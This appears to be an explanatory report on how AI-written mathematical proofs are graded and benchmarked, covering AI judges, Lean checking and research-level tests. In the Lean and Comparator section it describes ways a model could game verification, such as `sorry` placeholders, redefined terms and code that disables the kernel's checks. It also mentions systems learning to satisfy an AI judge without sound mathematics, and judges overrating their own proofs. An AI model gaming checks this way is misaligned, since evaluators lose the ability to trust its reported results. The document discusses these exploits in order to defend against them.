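Olympiad graders mark each solution from 0 to 7, following a rubric that lists the partial results worth points. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that most solutions get either 5 to 7 points or 0 to 2, because the solver has either essentially solved the problem or not. The low-scoring solutions include some that reach the right answer without proving it. On one problem in their test IMO-ProofBench, for example, OpenAI's o3 found the only function that meets the conditions but checked only functions whose graphs are straight lines.

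The best measurement of how often graders disagree comes from Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*. Thirteen judges, all former Olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection, marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect in four weeks. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

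(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

The estimated error rate is about 5% per judge. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked a mistake, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them. The true rate may be higher, since a flaw that both judges miss counts as agreement.

Graders may also mark a proof differently if they know that an AI wrote it. Dekoninck and colleagues submitted AI solutions to two university contests in 2025. The Putnam graders knew that the solutions came from AI, though not from which model, while the jury of the Miklós Schweitzer contest in Hungary did not know that AI was involved.

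Expert grading takes a lot of time. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours assessing five models' solutions to 272 university-level problems, or about 45 minutes per solution if each was read once. Research proofs take longer. Scientific American reports that review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, and that First Proof cut this to two days by paying graders to meet in person.

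AI can speed up this work without deciding the grade. Partway through the Open Proof Corpus project, the judges began to receive an AI-written list of possible faults in each proof, with no verdict. They said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. Their agreement with the verdicts of the model that wrote the lists did not change significantly, which suggests that the lists didn't simply pull them towards those verdicts.

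### AI judges

An AI judge receives the problem, the proof and grading instructions, often with a rubric and a reference solution. The Open Proof Corpus tested several models as judges on 292 proofs, 36% of which humans had marked as correct.

| Judge | Agreement with the human grade | Cost for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | $118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | $135 |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | $30 |
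| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | $4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | $20 |

As a grader, GPT-5 cost at most about 40 cents per proof and agreed with a human almost as often as two humans agreed with each other. Some of its disagreements must be the humans' mistakes. If the human grades are wrong 5% of the time, independently of GPT-5's errors, GPT-5 is wrong about 6% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse than a judge that rejects every proof, which would have agreed with the humans 64% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the material being graded. On 560 solutions to Putnam problems, GPT-5 agreed 83.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 70.9%.

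Agreement rates do not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In QEDBench, several judges were too lenient. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the solutions, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every solution the experts passed, it must have passed about 70% of the ones they failed. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient but still inflated average scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

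Correlations can hide this problem, because a judge that added ten points to every model's score would still correlate perfectly with experts. Luong and colleagues built a judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave it a reference solution and a rubric for each problem, and compared its average scores for 14 models with those of experts. The correlation was 0.96 on their basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, but averaging over 30 problems lets errors on individual proofs cancel out.

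Their IMO-GradingBench is a harder test because it scores the judge on each of 1,000 solutions. The judge must sort them into four categories (7 points, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0) without a rubric or reference solution. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time. This is compatible with the much higher accuracy reported in the Open Proof Corpus, where judges only had to pass or fail each proof. A judge that gives 1 point to a solution worth 0 chooses the wrong category but would still be right to fail it.

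Luong and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the missing reference solutions and rubrics, but the reference solutions may matter less than this suggests. When the Open Proof Corpus team gave eight judges the official solutions, the changes in their accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +4.7 points, with no significant gain.

A reference solution can also make an AI judge too strict with unfamiliar proofs. In one case that Luong and colleagues describe, a solution took a new approach but omitted a necessary condition from its main lemma. The condition was easy to supply, so the human grader gave 6 points out of 7, while the AI judge marked the whole solution as wrong. In another case, the judge missed a plain logical error. The solution had shown that A ≥ B and A ≥ C, and concluded that B ≥ C.

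Cheaper AI judges may be good enough when they are given a correct proof and a rubric. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested this on 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench. Three inexpensive open-weight models matched human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, for as little as a hundredth of the cost. With only 200 solutions, the test could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

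### MathArena's jury of three models

For the 2026 USA Olympiad, the MathArena team combined rubrics, several judges and human review. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem from several reference solutions. The researchers had to heavily revise most of these because some ruled out minor variations on a valid approach. They later found that small flaws in the rubrics' wording had still misled the judges. Gemini also rewrote every solution in a standard format, leaving the mathematics unchanged, to reduce the influence of style.

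GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded each solution out of seven and could run code to check calculations. If their marks were within two points of each other (the intended threshold was one point, but there was a bug), the lowest mark counted. Otherwise, each judge saw all three assessments and graded again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. The team used the lowest mark because AI judges are often too generous. Finally, the researchers reviewed every solution themselves.

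| Model that wrote the solutions | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Human review barely changed the jury's totals. The percentages are consistent with four attempts at each of six problems, for a maximum of 168 points per model. If so, the review changed the totals for Gemini and Opus by one point each and did not change GPT-5.4's total.

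Two of the three judges would have been unreliable on their own. Gemini overrated its own solutions by 11 percentage points and Opus overrated its own by 12. This was mainly due to leniency rather than favouritism, since Gemini overrated Opus's solutions by even more, 19 points. Weaker solutions have more faults for a lenient judge to excuse. Of the points that the human reviewers had deducted, Opus restored 22% for its own solutions and 23% for Gemini's. Gemini restored 44% for its own and 36% for Opus's, which suggests at most a modest preference for its own work. GPT-5.4 agreed closely with the reviewers, but its own solutions had so few faults that it could hardly have overrated them.

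The Open Proof Corpus gives more evidence that models have trouble finding their own errors. Three of the four models compared were less accurate when grading their own proofs than when grading any other model's. For example, o3 graded only 76.9% of its own proofs correctly.

The close match between the jury and the human reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers read the judges' explanations while checking the solutions. Many solutions to the two geometry problems consisted of pages of algebra. For those, the reviewers assumed that the judges had together found every fault, and mainly checked that the deductions were consistent. If all three judges missed an error in one of those solutions, the reviewers would have missed it too.

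### What Lean and Comparator check

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that every step of a formal proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results, so persuasive writing cannot hide a gap. The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the intended one, whether it is new, or whether a person could learn anything from the proof.

Running Lean on a submission is not enough if the model that wrote it might exploit loopholes. For example, Lean will compile a file that has the word `sorry` in place of a proof, with only a warning. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath Erdős and MathArena's ArXivLean therefore check submissions with Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean.

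As Epoch AI explains, Comparator first checks that the submitted theorem statement is identical to the evaluator's own copy. Every definition behind the statement must match too, since a model could otherwise make a hard theorem trivial by redefining a term such as "prime". Comparator then checks the proof's axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. FrontierMath Erdős permits only Lean's three standard axioms. `sorry` counts as an extra axiom, so a proof that contains it fails.

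Lastly, Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again, because a submission can contain code that turns off the kernel's checks or inserts unchecked results while the file compiles. Comparator compiles the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where such code cannot change the verdict. The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

None of this helps if the evaluator's own statement is wrong. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The statement that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers is false in Lean, because 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. Someone who wrote a conjecture with this kind of subtraction could accidentally set a much easier problem, and Comparator would accept a valid solution to it.

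The original wording of a problem can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI describes an earlier project that ran a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One problem used the word "density", which has several meanings for infinite sets of numbers. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom compared each machine-translated statement with the original problem.

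### When a formal score understates ability

A model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Human mathematicians cite standard theorems, but many of these are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The model has to prove them first, which can take more work than the new argument. Suppose a model finds a proof for $50 but would need another $400 to prove the missing theorems. With a limit of $300 per problem, it scores zero, the same as a model that made no progress. Epoch AI warns that, for this reason, scores on FrontierMath Erdős may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

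Evaluators cannot easily avoid the problem by translating the model's ordinary proof into formal language themselves. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes automatic translation as brittle and extremely challenging, so a failed translation doesn't show that the original proof was wrong.

Two comparisons suggest how large the effect might be. On 114 Putnam problems in the Open Proof Corpus, human judges accepted almost 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs, while the best formal model in the comparison, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of the problems. That gap also includes differences in the two models' mathematical ability. The second comparison uses the same model on different problems. In MathArena's September 2026 tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% on final-answer questions from recent research papers and 35.8% on ArXivLean, which asks for formal proofs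 of theorems from such papers.

The format may also change which model looks best. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% on the final-answer questions, behind GPT-6.1 Sol, but led on ArXivLean with 47.2%. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that its coding skills helped. But ArXivLean has only 53 theorems, and Claude's lead of six problems is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Scores on formal proof benchmarks also depend heavily on which theorems the test builder keeps. The human reviewer for ArXivLean kept only statements whose proofs a model could reasonably write in Lean. Without that step, models scored near zero.

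### How grading errors change a score

Suppose a model writes ten proofs, four of them sound, and an AI judge passes 15% of unsound proofs and fails 10% of sound ones. On average, the judge passes 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 of the sound proofs and 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 of the unsound ones. The reported score is 45%, close to the true 40%, but one in five of the proofs that pass is unsound.

If only one of the ten proofs is sound, the same judge passes on average 0.9 sound proofs and 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 unsound ones. The reported score is 22.5%, more than double the true 10%, and 60% of the passes are false. The judge's accuracy barely changes, falling from 87% to 85.5%. False passes distort the result more here because there are more unsound proofs to pass and fewer sound ones.

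In general, if a share t of the proofs is sound, this judge reports an average score of

0.90t + 0.15(1 − t) = 0.15 + 0.75t.

If a judge accepts 15% of flawed proofs and rejects 10% of sound ones, a model that never writes a sound proof still scores 15%. An evaluator who knows these two error rates can correct the reported score by subtracting 0.15 and dividing by 0.75, similar to correcting a multiple-choice score for guessing. But the rates vary between judges and kinds of problem, so to estimate them the evaluator needs expert grades for a sample of the same proofs.

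The table shows the average reported score under other grading procedures, assuming that three AI judges make independent errors at the same rates, the expert makes no errors, and the model can formalise half of its sound proofs.

| Grading procedure | Four of ten sound | One of ten sound |
|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 45% | 22.5% |
| Majority of three AI judges | 43% | 15% |
| All three AI judges must pass the proof | 29% | 8% |
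| One AI judge, then an expert checks every pass | 36% | 9% |
| Proof checker | 20% | 5% |

Requiring all three judges to accept a proof, which resembles MathArena's rule of taking the lowest mark, removes nearly all false passes but also rejects 27% of sound proofs. Real judges would catch fewer unsound proofs than the table shows, because the same persuasive mistake can mislead all three. The proof checker halves both scores, which preserves their ratio but badly understates what the model can do.

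On a hard test, having an expert check every proof graded as a pass is a good use of limited time. If one proof in ten is sound, the expert reads about two of every ten proofs. At QEDBench's pace, that takes less than two hours, compared with seven and a half for all ten.

Lemmata's small test of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge of its own proofs shows the same pattern. On the 2024 Putnam, eight of its 12 solutions passed both rounds of self-checking, and the author thought seven of those were sound. The author then tried six unsolved Erdős problems, expecting no correct solutions. One solution passed both rounds, but it relied entirely on a false theorem attributed to a textbook that does not contain it. In a new session, Gemini confirmed the theorem without web search but rejected it with web search.

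If a harness keeps generating unsound proofs until the judge accepts one, the chance of a false pass grows from 15% on one try to 80% over ten independent tries. A system that revises its proofs in response to a judge may also learn to satisfy the judge without fixing the mathematics. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes such a system for Olympiad problems, recommends treating a gap between the automatic and human grades as a possible sign of this problem. The researchers also had Olympiad medallists and mathematicians grade the proofs from one full run with each of two models.

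## Interpreting scores on research-level and unsolved mathematics

GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch correctly, but only two of the 68 in FrontierMath Erdős. A mathematician had already proved each First Proof result in at most 12 pages, so a system that fails on one has missed a fairly short proof. Nobody had solved any of the Erdős problems when Epoch AI released them, and some may be unsolvable with current methods. A low score on unsolved problems is harder to interpret because nobody knows how high a score was possible.

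### First Proof's first two batches

In the informal first batch of February 2026, anyone could try the ten problems for a week before the First Proof team released its own solutions. The team did not check how much people had helped the AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an internal model probably got at least five right, including the question about ε-light sets. OpenAI first counted a sixth but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts on some problems. Because of this involvement, the results don't give a success rate for the model working alone.

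The team ran the second batch itself, starting on 28 May. It tested only public models and harnesses built on them, with a limit of 24 hours and no human input. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that this ruled out Google's Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos. Thirty experts then judged 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees for each.

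| System | Main base model | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | None added | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. UCLA's harness earned passing grades on the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil earned passing grades on two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, but submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Its attempt at Problem 4 cost $951 and was wrong. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Abouzaid worries that mathematicians will soon need large research budgets to pay for such queries.

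Abouzaid and colleagues had contributors test their draft problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the final ten. This screening probably had little effect on most of the scores, because it did not include GPT-5.5 Pro and the team dropped only two drafts at this stage. It put Momus at a greater disadvantage, because Momus's base model had already failed every problem once. Technical faults also corrupted parts of the Momus run, so its single pass is poor evidence about Gemini.

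The contributors recorded how long each proof had taken them, or how long they thought it would take someone else. These times poorly predicted what the systems could do.

| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
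| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the published literature, in subject or in method. Problem 2, which three systems solved, fits this explanation. Richard Schwartz, the problem's author, had earlier proved a related conjecture, and all three systems adapted that proof. He thought a good graduate student who knew the proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years.

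### Where the proofs went wrong

The referees repeatedly found solutions that covered routine steps in great detail and rushed the hardest one. On Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote at length about easy material, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. On Problem 4, it cited an earlier paper for essentially the theorem it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, it used a published result as if it held everywhere, when the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a negligible set of cases. Closing that gap was the main difficulty of the problem.

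The p²⁰ formula for a 20-step proof does not describe failures like these, because it treats all steps as equally reliable. A proof can have 19 sound steps and lack the only one that needed a new idea. Counting correct steps would make such a proof look nearly finished, but the referees rejected all three.

Passing grades also went to very different achievements. On Problem 5, ProofCouncil found a new argument that proved a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did. On Problem 2, its solution followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. Referees said a journal would probably reject a human author for that, but their instructions were not to fail correct mathematics for bad citations. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil settled some values of p and passed, although neither it nor the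 contributors had answered the question for every p.

### The third batch

For the October 2026 batch, First Proof raised the limit on proof length from 8 pages to 12. Referees now scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. A wrong solution could lose points, and declining to answer scored 0. The base models below are from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), and the results are from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*.

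| System | Main base model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None added | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

A harness doesn't always help. MerLean got three fewer problems right than Astra did alone. Siege declined half of the problems, but two of the five solutions it submitted were wrong.

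First Proof reports that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil have each improved by two problems since June. For ProofCouncil, that comparison appears to include Problem 6, which it might have solved if the servers had worked. The June referees passed only six of its solutions. OpenAI's improvement from five to seven is less than one standard error, and the problems were different, so it is weak evidence of progress on its own. The drop in cost is clearer. OpenAI's computing cost for all ten problems fell from $117 in June to $36, and ProofCouncil's cost fell to $1,888.

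Humanize's score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, but after reading its solutions, the reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Even the best systems remained weak at citing earlier work. Only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's did so adequately.

### Objections to announced successes

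AI companies and individual users have announced solutions to unsolved problems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in July a user of Claude Fable 5 presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives four reasons why such announcements are poor evidence of AI systems' general capability. People announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost. It is also often unclear how much a human guided the work, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

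Unreported failures matter most for estimating a success rate. Ten announced solutions could come from ten attempted problems or from a thousand. The solutions are equally correct in both cases, but a mathematician with a new problem would have much more reason to expect the model to solve it in the first case.

Bloom also objected to using Erdős problems as a measure because the problems on his website vary enormously in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure, and the solutions were simple variations on known techniques. Bloom did not build the site as a test, and Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes a blog post in which he hoped that modern methods would clear up the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting ones. A rising count of solved problems may therefore mostly reflect easy problems that nobody had tried. Bloom makes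 exceptions for a few problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős was designed to meet most of these objections. Epoch AI fixed the problems, budget and harness in advance, published them, and reported every failure. Bloom picked about a tenth of the open problems on his site, choosing those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The selection reflects his taste, and the problems overlap somewhat. Seven concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A single insight could in principle solve all seven and add ten points to a score.

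In the September 2026 run, one of GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. The first concerns infinite graphs in which deleting a few edges makes any finite part bipartite. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that giving the two ends of every edge different colours could require infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of deletions grew with the size of the part. Astra proved that three colours are enough if that number grows slowly enough.

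Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra using larger budgets and different settings. These brought the number of problems solved at least once to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (colouring) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
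| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 140 times the $1,586 total for the cheapest successful attempt at each of the five problems. An announcement could accurately give $1,586 as the cost of five solutions and leave out the other attempts, which is the kind of omission Tao objects to. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI put the token cost of ten solutions it announced in August at roughly $2,000. Without the cost of the failures, readers cannot tell from that figure what solving another ten would cost.

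Astra attempted 56 of the other 63 problems between two and five times each, 172 attempts in all, and failed every time. If the attempts were independent, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 2%. The evidence about any single problem is much weaker, because three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 63% at the usual 95% limit. Astra may therefore be able to solve some of the 56.

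### What the 3% score measured

By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The 3% is the score of a pre-release version of Astra that had one attempt per problem and a $300 budget, and had to write its proofs in Lean. The 25% includes every problem solved by then, with any number of attempts and with or without AI. Several of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

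Epoch AI underestimated what Astra's attempts cost, which gives some idea of how a larger budget would have affected the score. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of a cheaper model, and attempts that reached the budget limit actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved Problem 1 in that run for $405, but Epoch AI did not count the solution because it was over budget. With a limit of about $550, the score would have been three problems instead of two. Epoch AI's later attempts added two more, but they combined larger budgets with repeated tries and other changes, so they don't isolate the effect of budget.

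Epoch AI compares two versions of the unit distance proof. The written version is 18 pages long, while the Lean version has 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. OpenAI's October release suggests that requiring Lean can lower a score considerably. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents 63% of the release's 372 problems as fully solved, but that only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. At least a third of the full solutions would therefore have failed a test that accepted only Lean. To measure the effect of requiring Lean directly, Epoch AI could ask Astra for ordinary written proofs of the same 68 problems and have experts grade them.

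An outside evaluator can test only the models that companies make available, and has to guess how best to run them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI's October results took an average of $100 to $1,000 of computing each. That range includes Epoch AI's limit, so a larger budget per problem probably doesn't explain all the additional solutions. A stronger model, better prompts or the freedom to write ordinary proofs could each have made a difference. OpenAI disclosed its prompts for only ten results, which makes these explanations hard to separate.

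**The choice of problems.** Bloom chose hard problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead took 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, at most one per paper. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The table compares success rates on four collections. The models, budgets and grading also differ, so the problems account for only part of the variation.

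| Collection | Solved | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, third batch (GPT-6 Astra) | 7 of 10 (70%) | Expert referees |
| Random recent conjectures | About 105 of 200 (52%) | Another run of the same AI model |
| Open problems OpenAI tried for its October release | About 234 of 4,000 (6%) | Lean for some, written proofs for others |
| FrontierMath Erdős (GPT-6 Astra) | 2 of 68 (3%) | Lean |

The 52% figure is easy to overrate. Of the counterexamples from the first two models that passed the AI review, about 60% were objects that any specialist would try early on. Some exploited the absence of a condition that whoever posed the conjecture had probably forgotten to state. One counterexample was a graph with a single vertex. Jenne and colleagues did not ask experts to check the solutions. The study is still useful because it also counts the unresolved conjectures and a typical run cost less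 than two dollars.

In September, the Erdős score was good evidence that Astra was unlikely to solve an important open problem for $300 and deliver the proof in Lean. Epoch AI similarly described such breakthroughs as real but still fairly uncommon. The score was not evidence that the other 66 problems were beyond AI. Two months later, there were solutions to at least 12 problems that Astra had not solved in any of Epoch AI's September attempts.

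Future models' training data may include published solutions, so the way they are scored will also have to change. Epoch AI plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. Of the original 68 problems, 51 were still unsolved in late October. Those 51 exclude the two problems that Astra solved, so a future model of equal ability would probably score zero on them. Comparing that zero with Astra's original 3% would wrongly suggest a decline in ability.

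### FrontierMath: Open Problems

An earlier Epoch AI benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, avoids both Lean and human graders by asking for answers that a program can check. One example is finding a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry group, M₂₃. Checking a proposed polynomial is quick, but no known method can find one. Contributors also rate how significant a solution would be, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough".

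The format gives a model no credit for proving that the polynomial does not exist, whereas FrontierMath Erdős accepts a disproof. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable as set, so the highest possible score would be between 60% and 90%, and nobody knows which problems to exclude.

The checking programs, or verifiers, can be faulty as well. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not accept correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find an algorithm that decides whether changing a single crossing can untie a given knot. Epoch AI had used this problem at the launch as its example of a possible breakthrough, yet a model that solved it might have received no credit. A verifier could also accept an incorrect algorithm, because some verifiers only test algorithms on a set of difficult cases. Passing those tests is strong evidence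 that an algorithm always works, but not a proof.

Solved problems are removed from the benchmark, so it has no running score for comparing models. It is more useful for tracking the levels of significance at which AI has solved problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first success, on a "moderately interesting" problem. Two users got the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then found that three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, could already solve it at least some of the time in its own harness, which nobody had known.

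At the launch, Epoch AI also listed reasons to discount a future solution. A person might have supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper might contain most of the answer, or a company might have used a supercomputer to search the possibilities. Listing these in advance makes it harder for sceptics to invent new objections after a success and for enthusiasts to ignore those already listed.

### OpenAI's October proofs as evidence

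OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 papers on 372 open problems, and its most important results are far beyond anything in First Proof. One is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and mathematicians could previously rule them out only in a sliver that keeps getting narrower. The result has a Lean proof. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the library's own definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake in the statement. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

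Tao's objections apply only partly to this release. OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems and gave some indication of how much computing it used, but the human contribution to most results is unclear. The zeta proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more computing than average. The release is therefore enough to estimate roughly how often the standard procedure succeeds, but not how often a model could produce a theorem as important as the zeta result.

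Unlike obscure problems, these theorems had occupied specialists for decades, so an overlooked published solution is unlikely. The proofs may still rely heavily on known techniques, as most human proofs do. The zeta paper introduces a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers that survive a series of exclusions) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

### Whether finding questions is harder

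All these tests begin with a statement that a person wrote. Abouzaid and colleagues argue that finding good conjectures and the right concepts matters at least as much as proving the conjectures, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing AI's ability to find either. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician quoted by Epoch AI, says that discovering the statement of a key lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it. He describes his own research as primarily a search for the most basic situation that mathematicians don't understand, with problem-solving second.

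The autumn theorems weaken part of this argument. A 199-page proof needs many intermediate results, or lemmas, and the model found them unless OpenAI's staff supplied them. AI can therefore probably find lemmas, even if that is the harder part of a proof.

The theorems are much weaker evidence about models' ability to choose what to study, because mathematicians had posed the famous problems and established their importance long before. Jenne and colleagues also found that models introduced very few definitions of their own, although most proofs of a single conjecture need none. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described even the best AI results so far as applications of known techniques, and said that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

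The zeta theorem is a less clear-cut case. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who says nobody imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. Recognising that the weaker statement was within reach took good judgement. If the model chose that target, it did some of the work that Litt considers hardest, but if OpenAI's researchers chose it, the result is evidence only that the model can prove a statement it is given.

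## Estimating the rate of progress from benchmark scores

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 6% of problems solved in July 2025 to 98% in September 2026. Progress was clearly fast, but whether it was also accelerating depends on the scale used for the scores and on how much of the rise came from the revised test that Epoch AI released in June 2026.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 on two scales

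The table lists six record scores and the test version for each. The first five are Epoch AI's figures, and the sixth, GPT-6 Astra's, comes from OpenAI. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a forecasting question that opened the day the tier was announced, gives the starting score, and The Decoder reports Claude Fable 5's.

The last column gives the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and each increase of 0.69 doubles the ratio of problems solved to problems failed.

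| Date | Model | Version | Solved | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 1 | 3 of 48 | 6.3% | −2.71 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 6 of 48 | 12.5% | −1.95 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 15 of 48 | 31.3% | −0.79 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 18 of 48 | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 36 of 41 | 87.8% | 1.97 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 40 of 41 | 97.6% | 3.69 |

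Progress over the same 14 months looks different on the two scales. The last column below roughly corrects for the faults in version 1.

| Period | Percentage points per month | Log-odds per month | Log-odds per month, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to January 2026 | 4.2 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.3 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| June to September 2026 | 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Measured in percentage points, progress nearly tripled in speed and then slowed again. The slowdown was unavoidable because only 12 points remained after Fable 5, about one month's worth at the earlier pace. Measured in log-odds, which have no upper limit, progress sped up in early 2026 and then continued at the faster pace.

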